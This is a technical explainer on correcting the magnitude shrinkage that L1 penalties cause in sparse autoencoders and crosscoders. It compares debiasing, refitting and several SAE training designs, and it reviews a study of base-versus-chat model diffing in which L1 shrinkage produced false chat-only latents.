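In regression (A), x − b takes the place of Y, and X becomes D, the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions. These have length one instead of √n, so the factor 1/n disappears:

fᵈ = f + MDᵀr.

With M = I, the correction adds dⱼ·r to each latent's activation. This equals λ for every active latent in an exact lasso solution, but only on average with a trained encoder. For an isolated latent, the correction also fixes the encoder's imprecision, as refitting does. The starting estimate doesn't have to come from a lasso solver, but the guarantees require its total error to be small.

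The correction also adds dⱼ·r to inactive latents. In an exact solution, this term is at most λ and may be negative. With λ = 0.5, an isolated latent of strength 0.4 has a reported magnitude of 0 and a corrected magnitude of 0.4. The correction can therefore change a reported zero, which refitting cannot do. It also removes the jump that made refitting risky for patching, so strengths of 0.49 and 0.51 on two prompts give corrected magnitudes of 0.49 and 0.51.

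The drawback of debiasing is that almost all of the 16,384 latents in a typical dictionary get a non-zero value. Most of these values come from interference. Even if the confidence intervals were perfectly calibrated, testing every latent at the 5 per cent level would flag about 800 absent latents.

The choice of M matters whenever directions overlap. With M = I, the corrected magnitude is the projection of x − b onto dⱼ, minus what the other latents contribute along dⱼ at their reported magnitudes. Those magnitudes are biased, so the subtraction is wrong too. In the three-latent example, the lasso returned 3.57, 3.57 and 5.71 instead of 5 for all three. Adding λ = 1 to each gives 4.57, 4.57 and 6.71, which moves the third further from 5.

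A better M can do more than refitting can. In the earlier example, where two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are present at strengths 5 and 0.5 and λ = 1, the weaker latent doesn't fire.

| Method | Strong latent | Weak latent |
|---|---|---|
| True strength | 5 | 0.5 |
| Lasso | 4.25 | 0 |
| Refitting on the support | 5.25 | 0 |
| Debiasing with M = I | 5.25 | 0.875 |
| Debiasing with M = (DᵀD)⁻¹ | 5 | 0.5 |

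The last row avoids refitting's overestimate of the strong latent because M accounts for the directions of both the silent and active latents. However, the example has no noise, and DᵀD has an inverse because there are only two directions.

### Do the conditions hold for an activation?

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents and activations with 2,304 entries, √n / log p is 48 / 9.7, or about 5. It is about 3 for Wright and Sharkey's SAEs on Pythia-70M, which had between 13 and 81 latents active on an average token. The gap looks larger in Li's form of the condition, because with 50 active latents (s log p)² is about 235,000, roughly a hundred times the 2,304 entries.

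These are rough guides, since an asymptotic condition doesn't specify where the method starts to fail. The same guide gives about 5 both for Smith's simulations, where coverage remained good with 30 non-zero coefficients, and for the largest of Javanmard and Montanari's, where coverage of the 50 non-zero coefficients was at least 96 per cent. Tens of active latents therefore don't rule the method out on their own. But the SAE that Basu and colleagues trained has 1,455 active latents and 3,584 entries, so Bellec and Zhang's multiplier would be about 1.7. The standard correction would be far too small for such a dense support, even if everything else in the theory applied.

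The design matrix is a more serious obstacle. DᵀD is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of rank at most 2,304, so it has no inverse. Σ̂ also has no inverse whenever p exceeds n, but the theorems can handle that case because they assume the rows of X are a random sample from a population whose covariance is invertible. The rows of D are the 2,304 coordinates of a trained model's activation space. They are not a random sample, so there is no population covariance to estimate.

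Javanmard and Montanari also give a bound for a fixed design: the leftover bias is at most the largest entry of MDᵀD − I times the total error in the starting magnitudes. At this dictionary size, the rank limit prevents any M from keeping every entry below about 0.019. If 50 latents are each short by λ, the bound allows a leftover bias of 0.95λ, almost as much as the shrinkage that debiasing was meant to remove.

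The leftover bias can typically be much smaller than the bound. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, and the sign is positive as often as negative, so the 50 errors would mostly cancel. Even with M = I, the leftover bias would be around 0.15λ. But learned dictionaries are not random, and some contain nearly parallel pairs. For a pair with a cosine of 0.97, a row of M that completely separates the two directions multiplies the noise by about four. Refitting has the same instability when both latents are active.

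The noise assumption fits activations worst. W is whatever part of x the true features in the dictionary don't explain. It includes features the dictionary lacks, which point in particular directions and recur on particular kinds of text. Suppose the error term has length 10. If we treat it as independent noise over 2,304 entries, σ is 0.21 and an isolated latent's interval is its corrected magnitude ± 0.41. Now suppose part of the error term is a missing feature of strength 3 whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with dⱼ. This feature shifts the corrected magnitude by 0.9, more than twice the half-width of the interval, on every token where it appears at that strength.

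A 95 per cent interval also poses a conceptual problem for a single token. It describes what would happen if we drew the noise again, but running the model again on the same prompt gives the same x and the same error term, apart from rounding.

So in regression (A), the correction can give a useful estimate, but its standard interval has no justification. A researcher could check how far off the interval is by adapting Battey and Reid's test. They would take activations in which the latent is very likely absent, add a known multiple of dⱼ, run the encoder, and count how often the interval contains the amount added. This would measure coverage over those activations, with their real error terms, rather than over hypothetical draws of noise.

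### The outcome regression fits the theory better

In regression (B), which relates behaviour to latent magnitudes, the observations are prompts. (s log p)² is about 9,400 if 10 of the 16,384 latents matter and about 38,000 if 20 do. A researcher who needs more observations can run more prompts. The rows are also a random sample if the prompts are. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of texts than to the number of tokens.

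The covariance condition now depends on how magnitudes vary together across prompts, and no longer directly on the angles between decoder directions. Latents that never fire have to be dropped, because a column of zeros makes the covariance matrix singular. Two latents that nearly always fire together in the same proportion make it nearly singular. If their correlation is 0.95 and they don't overlap with other latents, each coefficient's interval is about three times as long as it would be for an uncorrelated latent. The longer intervals are appropriate, because such prompts provide little evidence about which of the two latents matters.

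Rare latents cause a different difficulty. A latent that fires on 0.1 per cent of prompts is active on only about 10 of 10,000, so those 10 responses largely determine its coefficient, and a normal approximation may be poor. Scaling the columns to unit variance puts each activation of such a latent about 32 standard deviations from zero, if it always fires at the same strength. The theorems assume predictors with thin tails, and the n they require depends on how thin the tails are. Without scaling, the L1 penalty treats latents differently according to their typical magnitude, and Battey and Reid point out that the debiased lasso has the same dependence on units.

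Shrunken magnitudes and an L1 penalty on β can bias the slope in opposite directions. Suppose that a latent has strength 2 whenever it fires, that λ in the SAE's loss is 0.5, and that the response rises by 1 per unit of true strength. The SAE outputs 1.5, so a regression without a penalty fits a rise of 2 to a magnitude of 1.5 and gives a slope of 1.33. An L1 penalty on β would lower that slope, perhaps to about 1 by coincidence. The debiased lasso would remove the bias from this penalty but not the bias from the shrunken magnitudes. Interpreting β per unit of refitted magnitude requires refitting f on every prompt before running the regression.

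Even with correct magnitudes, the interval covers an association, namely the average difference in response between prompts that differ by one unit in this latent and have the same values of all the others. If the true relation is curved, it covers the slope of the best linear approximation for that population of prompts. Battey and Reid note that a causal reading may be possible when the predictors take their values before the response, as with a genome and a later illness. Latent magnitudes do precede the model's output, but the prompt influences both, including through tokens and parts of the activation that the regression omits. The association can therefore differ greatly from the causal effect. Guo and colleagues' regression slopes usually had the wrong sign for the effect of ablation, and more prompts would make such slopes more precise without bringing them closer to that effect.

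The guarantee also applies only to a latent that the researcher chose in advance. Reporting only the latents with the largest estimates requires a further adjustment for selection.

### When debiasing and refitting agree

Debiasing with M = I and refitting give the same magnitude for a latent whose direction overlaps with no others. They also agree for overlapping latents if the correction is limited to the support, M is G⁻¹ (the inverse of the matrix of cosines between active directions), and no refitted magnitude is negative. Li's analysis starts from this relation between the lasso and least squares on its support. If p < n and M is the exact inverse of Σ̂, the debiased estimate is ordinary least squares on all the predictors, whatever the lasso selected.

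Refitting requires a nearly correct support, but it works with any overlap between active latents that isn't close to linear dependence. Debiasing can work with a wrong support if the total error in the starting magnitudes is small and M can separate the target latent from the rest of the dictionary. Neither method can add a direction that is missing from the dictionary.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. A row of M depends only on the dictionary, so a researcher can compute it once for each latent of interest. Correcting that latent on each token then takes one dot product with the error term, while refitting requires solving a new least-squares problem on each token.

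For ablating an active latent, refitting remains the better default because it accounts for overlaps within the support and keeps other latents at zero. Debiasing is more useful for latents that don't fire. After refitting, dⱼ·r is zero for every latent that keeps a positive magnitude, so debiasing with M = I changes only the other latents' values. In the two-latent example, the silent latent would get 0.375 instead of its true 0.5, because the strong latent's refitted magnitude includes part of the silent latent's contribution. Dividing by 1 − 0.5², the share of the silent latent's squared length that lies outside the active direction, recovers 0.5. A large debiased value for a latent that didn't fire is a reason to add it to the support and refit, or to ablate it as well, before concluding that the model doesn't use it on that token.

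## Training methods that do not penalise magnitudes

Refitting and debiasing correct the magnitudes of an SAE that was trained with an L1 penalty. Researchers can instead avoid the bias by training an SAE with a loss that doesn't grow with the magnitude of an active latent, or by picking one trained this way from a public library. Most of these designs date from 2024. They keep the linear decoder and change how the encoder determines which latents fire.

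### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into two paths, one for detecting a latent and one for measuring it. For latent j, with encoder weights wⱼ, the two paths compute

gate value: πⱼ = wⱼ·(x − b) + cⱼ

magnitude: mⱼ = ReLU(e^(sⱼ) wⱼ·(x − b) + c′ⱼ)

and the latent's activation fⱼ is mⱼ if πⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. Both paths use the same weights up to a learned scale e^(sⱼ), so the design adds only two numbers per latent.

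The loss has three terms: the squared error of the reconstruction, an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, and the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses the gate values as magnitudes. The last term is needed because the gate's on/off step has zero gradient, so the ordinary reconstruction error can't train the gate. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which stops the penalised gate values from influencing the dictionary.

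The gate is still an encoder trained with an L1 penalty, so its values still shrink, but the SAE uses only their sign. If both squared-error terms have the usual factor of ½ and λ is 1, an isolated latent of strength 5 has a gate value of 4 and a magnitude of 5. The gate stays closed for a latent of strength 0.8.

The magnitudes should be right on average because the scale sⱼ and the shift c′ⱼ affect only the ordinary reconstruction error. By the earlier rescaling argument, E[fⱼ(dⱼ·r)] is therefore zero at convergence instead of λE[fⱼ], and the relative reconstruction bias γ is 1. Measured values of γ were approximately 1 for Gated SAEs at every sparsity tested on GELU-1L, and Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern.

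A γ of 1 does not show whether individual latents are shrunk, but data with known coefficients can help check them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial activations built from random directions with positive and negative coefficients. It reports the factor by which each SAE's estimates must be multiplied to best match the true coefficients. For a Gated SAE with enough latents to cover both signs, the factor was 1.02 for positive coefficients and 1.04 for negative ones. For an SAE that subtracts a threshold from each magnitude, as the lasso does, the factors were 1.24 and 1.26 at a similar L0.

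Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried correcting magnitudes after training. They froze the directions of L1-trained SAEs for GELU-1L and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAEs' advantage in reconstruction. As with the gap between L1 and TopK SAEs, the rest must come from better directions, which a correction cannot provide if it keeps the dictionary fixed.

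Training a gated SAE requires a second pass through the decoder, which adds 50 per cent to the compute for each training step. Total training time rises by less, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations. Gated SAEs can also leave much of the dictionary unused. When Wieciech and colleagues trained one with 32,768 latents on an MLP output of Pythia-1B, 74 per cent of the latents were dead (they never fired) at an L0 of 64, even though training periodically re-initialised dead latents.

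Their own design lets one latent take positive and negative values, which cut the share of dead latents to 1 per cent. Two language-model judges, which were not told which method had produced each latent, both classified the two signs as opposite in meaning in only 1.5 per cent of cases, and 64 per cent looked like unrelated features packed into one latent. An ablation effect averaged over both signs may therefore mix two unrelated features.

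### JumpReLU

With shared weights, a Gated SAE computes the same function as an encoder with a single path and a JumpReLU activation: if z is the encoder's output before the activation function, then

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each latent has its own positive threshold θ, which determines whether the latent fires. Unlike the threshold in a ReLU encoder's offset, θ is not subtracted from the result.

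Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this encoder directly, with a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its magnitude. L1 was a proxy for this count of active latents. Because the new penalty does not depend on magnitude, it does not push active latents to shrink. Using the ½ form of the loss again, turning on an isolated latent of strength g lowers the reconstruction term by g²/2 and raises the penalty by λ. This reduces the total loss if g exceeds √(2λ), and the loss is then lowest when the latent's magnitude is g.

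A count has no slope on a single token, but the average loss over many tokens does have a slope in θ. A small increase in θ turns off the latent on the few tokens where z was just above θ. This makes the reconstruction worse and the penalty smaller, so θ should settle where the two effects balance. Training estimates this balance from the tokens in each batch whose z falls within a narrow window around θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a window 0.001 wide on normalised activations. A narrower window makes the estimate noisy, and a wider one makes it biased. Training updates all the other parameters using only the reconstruction error.

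On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary.

A hard threshold does not fix the problem with weak features. A feature just below θ still gets a magnitude of zero, so patching between two prompts on opposite sides of the threshold produces the same jump as it does after refitting. Interference can also push z over the threshold, so latents that barely fire tend to come out too strong.

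### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is only the squared error, so there is no penalty to tune, and L0 is k. Gao and colleagues found that refitting does not raise its magnitudes on average.

The fixed number of latents is also the main drawback, because a line of boilerplate gets the same number, k, as a dense sentence of legal argument. Gao and colleagues call this likely suboptimal and would prefer to fix the average number instead.

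Whether a latent fires depends on the strengths of the other latents, which can distort interventions. Suppose k = 2 and three isolated latents have strengths 5, 4 and 3. The third is reported as zero. If the second falls to 2 on another prompt, the third is reported as 3, though its own strength hasn't changed. Patching the third latent between the two prompts would add or remove a contribution of 3 when the true difference is zero. An L1 penalty can't produce this kind of error with isolated latents.

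BatchTopK relaxes the rule by keeping the largest outputs across a whole batch, k times as many as there are tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the competition within the batch, so the SAE then behaves like a JumpReLU one. The loss still doesn't penalise magnitudes. (Crosscoders trained this way appear in the next section.)

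Changing k after training can make reconstruction worse. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved slightly when they allowed a few more active latents than in training, but became substantially worse when they allowed more than that. Training on a weighted sum of the losses at k and 4k fixed this, but made reconstruction at k slightly less accurate.

In early experiments, up to 90 per cent of latents were dead when Gao and colleagues took no precautions. To reduce this, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Only 7 per cent of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty can also have many dead latents. In the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

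### Penalties that ease off

Statisticians also reduce the bias by keeping a penalty on magnitudes but weakening it for large ones. The adaptive lasso first makes a rough estimate of each coefficient, then runs a lasso in which each coefficient's penalty is divided by a power of the estimate's magnitude. SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) uses a curved penalty to do this in one step. The penalty's slope is λ for magnitudes up to λ, then falls steadily to zero at aλ, where a is conventionally 3.7. Beyond aλ, the penalty stays constant as the coefficient grows.

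The table gives the resulting magnitude of an isolated latent at three strengths, with λ = 1. The adaptive lasso divides its penalty by the first power of the estimate, which is assumed to be exact.

| Penalty | Strength 1.5 | Strength 3 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.83 | 2.67 | 9.9 |
| SCAD | 0.5 | 2.59 | 10 |
| Count of active latents | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |

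Both easing penalties protect strong latents and leave much of the bias on weak ones, which were already the worst affected.

Chaudhry and colleagues brought the adaptive lasso to SAEs in May 2026. Their adaptive elastic net SAE has an ordinary ReLU encoder and minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M) + λ₂‖f‖².

The weight wⱼ depends on a running average of latent j's magnitude over all tokens, including those where the latent is inactive. The squared penalty keeps the solution stable when active directions nearly coincide. Without it, the adaptive lasso often collapsed in experiments.

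The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, this method eliminates the shrinkage caused by L1, but there are three reasons to expect some bias in practice.

One difference from the classical adaptive lasso is that the penalty weights are set per latent rather than per activation. The classical method reduces the penalty on a coefficient when that coefficient is large. Here, a latent is penalised at the same rate at magnitude 10 as at magnitude 1, and that rate is lower for latents that are active often or strongly across the dataset.

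The weights also don't fall to zero for active latents. In the version run on Llama 3.1 8B, with settings carried over from Pythia-70M, wⱼ is the square root of a reference level divided by the latent's average activation, limited to between 0.01 and 10. The reference is the mean for the most active 5 per cent of latents, so a latent at that level has a weight of 1 and receives the full λ₁ penalty. With the 4,096 latents of the Pythia SAE, no weight could fall below 0.07, even if a single latent did all the firing. A latent that fires a hundred times less often than one at the reference level, at the same strength, is penalised ten times as much. Rare, specific latents, often the ones people want to ablate, would then shrink most. The paper's discussion contradicts its formula by describing frequently active latents as more heavily penalised.

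Finally, the squared penalty shrinks magnitudes too. For an isolated latent the minimum is at

f = (g − λ₁w) / (1 + 2λ₂).

If the loss sums squared errors over the entries of x, as printed, then with λ₂ = 0.0001 the divisor reduces magnitudes by only 0.02 per cent. But the paper's reported errors are clearly averages over entries. If training also averaged them, the effective λ₂ would be 512 times larger on Pythia-70M and 4,096 times larger on Llama, and the divisor would reduce magnitudes by about 9 and 45 per cent respectively. The proof doesn't rule out shrinkage this large, because the ideal solution to which the magnitudes converge includes the squared penalty.

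The measurements are compatible with some remaining shrinkage. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 128, the absolute entries of the reconstruction summed to 0.876 of the original's total, compared with 0.954 for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues don't report γ, which would show how much of the gap is bias.

In return, the adaptive elastic net leaves fewer latents dead than TopK does. At the same L0, 3 per cent were dead on Pythia-70M, against 12 per cent for TopK, and 39 per cent on Llama, against 80 per cent. But the TopK SAEs were trained without the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents, and they still explained more of the variance (0.90 against 0.85 on Pythia, 0.66 against 0.47 on Llama). For ablation and patching, where magnitudes matter most, there is little reason yet to prefer the adaptive elastic net to a design that does not penalise them.

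### Which public SAEs need a correction

Most intervention studies use SAEs that someone else trained, so the practical question is which penalty the release used.

| Release | Model | Activation rule | L1 penalty on magnitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-small-res-jb | GPT-2 small | ReLU | Yes |
| Dictionaries from *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Pythia-70M | ReLU | Yes |
| EleutherAI's Pythia SAEs | Pythia | TopK | No |
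| OpenAI's suite from Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | TopK | No |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | No |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | No |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | No |

GPT-2 small and Pythia each have some SAE releases that need a shrinkage correction and some that don't. If a paper describes its SAE only as "a Pythia SAE", readers can't tell whether the correction is needed.

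The activation rule isn't a reliable way to tell whether an SAE's magnitudes are shrunk either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that an early design by Glen Taggart had a jump in its activation function but didn't address the problems of L1. Gao and colleagues found that it is sometimes more efficient to train a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and apply TopK only afterwards. Such an SAE would look like a TopK SAE, but its magnitudes would still be too small. Conversely, a Gated SAE's configuration file may list an L1 coefficient even though the penalty applies only to the gate.

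If the documentation is unclear about whether training penalised magnitudes, the magnitude-weighted average of dⱼ·r can show this from a few thousand activations on text like the training data. In a converged SAE, the average is close to λ with an L1 penalty on magnitudes and close to zero without one. Common latents give the most reliable answer, because a rare one may fire only a handful of times in the sample. If the average is well above zero for most common latents, the study needs refitted magnitudes, regardless of the release's name.

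## A case in which shrinkage changed the conclusion

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines what that training adds to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A standard L1-trained dictionary seemed to show that the training had added more than 3,000 concepts, but most of these were also in the base model.

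The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024 for comparing models. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same token and computes one magnitude f for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat, one for reconstructing each model's activation. The directions can differ in length, and the size of a latent's contribution to each reconstruction is f times the length of that model's direction.

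If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent is no use for reconstructing the base model, so d_base should have a length near zero. The usual test for new concepts reverses this reasoning and treats a short d_base as evidence that the concept is new. With n_base and n_chat for the two lengths, the relative norm is

Δ = ½(1 + (n_chat − n_base) / max(n_chat, n_base)).

Latents with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, and those at 0.9 or above as chat-only. A latent is therefore chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

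### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

The L1 penalty in a crosscoder is λ times the sum of a latent's two contributions. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, overlaps with nothing else, and always appears with strength g_chat in one model and g_base in the other. If its latent contributes a to the chat reconstruction and b to the base reconstruction, the loss is

½(g_chat − a)² + ½(g_base − b)² + λ(a + b).

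This splits into two copies of the single-latent problem, so each model's contribution is reduced by λ separately, to a minimum of zero. With λ = 1 and strengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, the contributions are 1 and 0. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

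The test can go wrong even if the base direction doesn't vanish. If the penalty shrinks a latent's chat strength from 5 to 4 and its base strength from 1.8 to 0.8, its relative norm rises from 0.82 to 0.9, which is just enough for the latent to count as chat-only.

The penalty can push one of the two lengths to zero because it adds them. If it instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would be λ√(a² + b²), whose slope in b is zero at b = 0 whenever a is positive, so even a weak base contribution would be worth keeping. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment by Anthropic researchers in which this change left no model-exclusive latents.

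The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that activate together. Both options give the same reconstructions. They also have the same L1 penalty, because it depends on the total contribution, not the number of latents. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour the single shared latent.

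Decoupling becomes more likely when the two models use a concept on partly different texts. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents, one for the texts where both models use the concept and one per model for the texts where only that model does. But two latents, one per model, reach the same L1 loss and take up less of the dictionary. The chat-only latent is then specific to the chat model on only some of the tokens where it fires.

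Refitting the magnitudes on each token would not correct either fault. A base direction of length zero contributes nothing at any magnitude, and a decoupled pair may already have accurate magnitudes.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues therefore refitted the contribution to the base model directly. Their method, Latent Scaling, adapts the per-latent multipliers that Wright and Sharkey used for SAEs. It takes a latent's magnitudes and its chat direction, and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base model's activations h_base by least squares:

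β_base = argmin over β of Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d_chat − h_base,ᵢ‖² = Σᵢ fᵢ (d_chat · h_base,ᵢ) / (‖d_chat‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²),

where i runs over tokens. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat measures how specific the latent is. It should be near 0 for a concept that is new in the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. Any shrinkage in f affects both multipliers equally and cancels in the ratio.

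They repeated the fit on two other targets to tell the two faults apart. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. It is high when the base model contains the concept but no latent reconstructs it, as in complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. It is high when other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model, as in decoupling.

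The table works these ratios out for isolated concepts with λ = 1.

| Case | Strength in chat and base | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New in the chat model | 5 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 5 and 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shared latent | 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decoupled latent has an error ratio of 0.2 instead of 0 because its base-only partner also shrinks, which leaves λ in the base model's error term. A moderate error ratio therefore doesn't prove complete shrinkage unless the reconstruction ratio is low.

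### How many latents were new

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty and the other BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise magnitudes. They repeated this for four other pairs of models. In the table, an apparently new latent counts as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
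|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The false share is highest for the two narrow kinds of training, which probably added few concepts for the L1 crosscoder to find.

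A cut-off of 0.6 is lenient, since it accepts a concept that is more than half as strong in the base model. At stricter cut-offs, the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 201 latents with ratios below 0.4 and only 13 below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 below 0.4 and 301 below 0.2. BatchTopK therefore found a larger number of specific latents, even though far fewer of its latents passed the norm test.

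The norm test also misses many specific latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder. After the medical training, no latent passed the test, but 158 had ratios below 0.6, so a count of zero is poor evidence that fine-tuning added nothing.

Shrinkage only partly explains the L1 result. Error ratios among the apparently new Gemma latents reached only about 0.5, so complete shrinkage alone can't raise a ratio above 0.6. Other latents must have supplied part of the concept to the base model. Simple pairs explain few of these cases. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which could cover at most 3 per cent of the chat-only latents. About 60 per cent of those pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models may share the concept but use it differently. For the remaining latents that only appeared new, the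 base model's version of the concept was presumably spread over several latents.

The error ratios in the L1 crosscoder also rose with how often a latent fired (rank correlation 0.83), while the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. The L1 pattern matches Wright and Sharkey's frequency result for Pythia-70M, but incomplete retraining can't explain it, because Latent Scaling uses a closed formula and needs no retraining.

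Another group's crosscoder, trained on the same layer with an L1 penalty, also had both faults. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7 per cent had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents. Minder and colleagues describe this overlap as similar to that in their own L1 crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher.

### Patching latents into the base model

These ratios measure what the activations contain, and a latent could be specific to the chat model without affecting its behaviour. To test the effect on behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of a chosen set S of latents to the base model's activation,

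h_S = h_base + Σ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ (summed over S),

and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own, which is zero when the two agree. A set that lowers the divergence more accounts for more of the difference between the models.

The test used 512 conversations with responses from the chat model. The base and chat models differ most at the start of a response, so the study reports tokens 2 to 10 separately. Patching in all the latents, with the base model's reconstruction removed, closed 78 per cent of the gap on these tokens and 59 per cent over full responses. The two crosscoders scored almost the same, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one.

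The norm test found the latents responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each set in half by relative norm. In BatchTopK, the higher half closed 50 per cent of the early-token gap and the lower half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers instead ranked the same L1 latents by their error and reconstruction ratios, the better-ranked half closed nearly as much of the gap as the better half from BatchTopK.

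Relative norms varied less among the L1 crosscoder's latents. All 3,176 had relative norms between 0.9 and 1, compared with only 134 of the BatchTopK latents. But Latent Scaling succeeded on the same L1 latents, which shows that their effects differed and that the norm did not reflect this.

Decoupled latents would probably score badly because patching them in overshoots the chat model's activation. In the decoupling example above, the base activation already contains the concept at strength 5, and adding the chat-only latent's contribution of 4 raises it to 9, while the chat model has it at 5. In the complete shrinkage example, adding 1 to the existing 0.8 gives 1.8, close to the chat model's 2. This experiment therefore penalises decoupling much more than complete shrinkage.

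Many of the effective latents fire on template tokens, the special tokens that mark where a user's message or a model's response begins and ends. Replacing the base activations with chat activations on those tokens alone, without any crosscoder, worked as well as or slightly better than patching in the better half of the latents. The latents still add some detail about what changed. One fires when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

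### What the crosscoder leaves out

All the models in the study have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the crosscoders cover only middle layers. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an old one that now fires in new contexts.

The error term is a more serious limitation. Over full responses, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error term closed slightly more of the gap than the chat model's reconstruction did. On the early tokens, the error term did less than half as well. The latents therefore describe the start of a chat model's answer much better than the rest.

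In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap and its error term 30 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for each in the crosscoder. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because the model's response isn't linear. Part of the crosscoder's disadvantage comes from competition between latents. Training favours a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over a chat-specific one that lowers it by 1 in the chat model alone, and BatchTopK does not remove this bias.

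### Later crosscoder studies

Several studies from 2026 accept the criticism of L1, though none repeats the direct comparison. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason. So do Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) in *ChronoLens*, which compares languages and historical periods instead of models. They also relabel a latent as shared if its direction helps explain the other conditions. As a further check, they train a second crosscoder on data with the conditions shuffled, and trust the original only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the second.

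Two other papers support the suspicion that the penalty causes clear peaks at the extremes of the norm distribution. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama and Qwen models with BatchTopK and found that even the most exclusive latents had a nonzero norm in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no clear separation into three groups. But both papers compare different architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

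BatchTopK has also proved too insensitive for some purposes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, for example models trained on a false fact about baking. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders yielded a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in at most five of them. A version with an extra loss on the difference between the base and fine-tuned models succeeded in all ten. When the researchers gave this version two identical models, its relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the added sensitivity did not produce false differences in that test.

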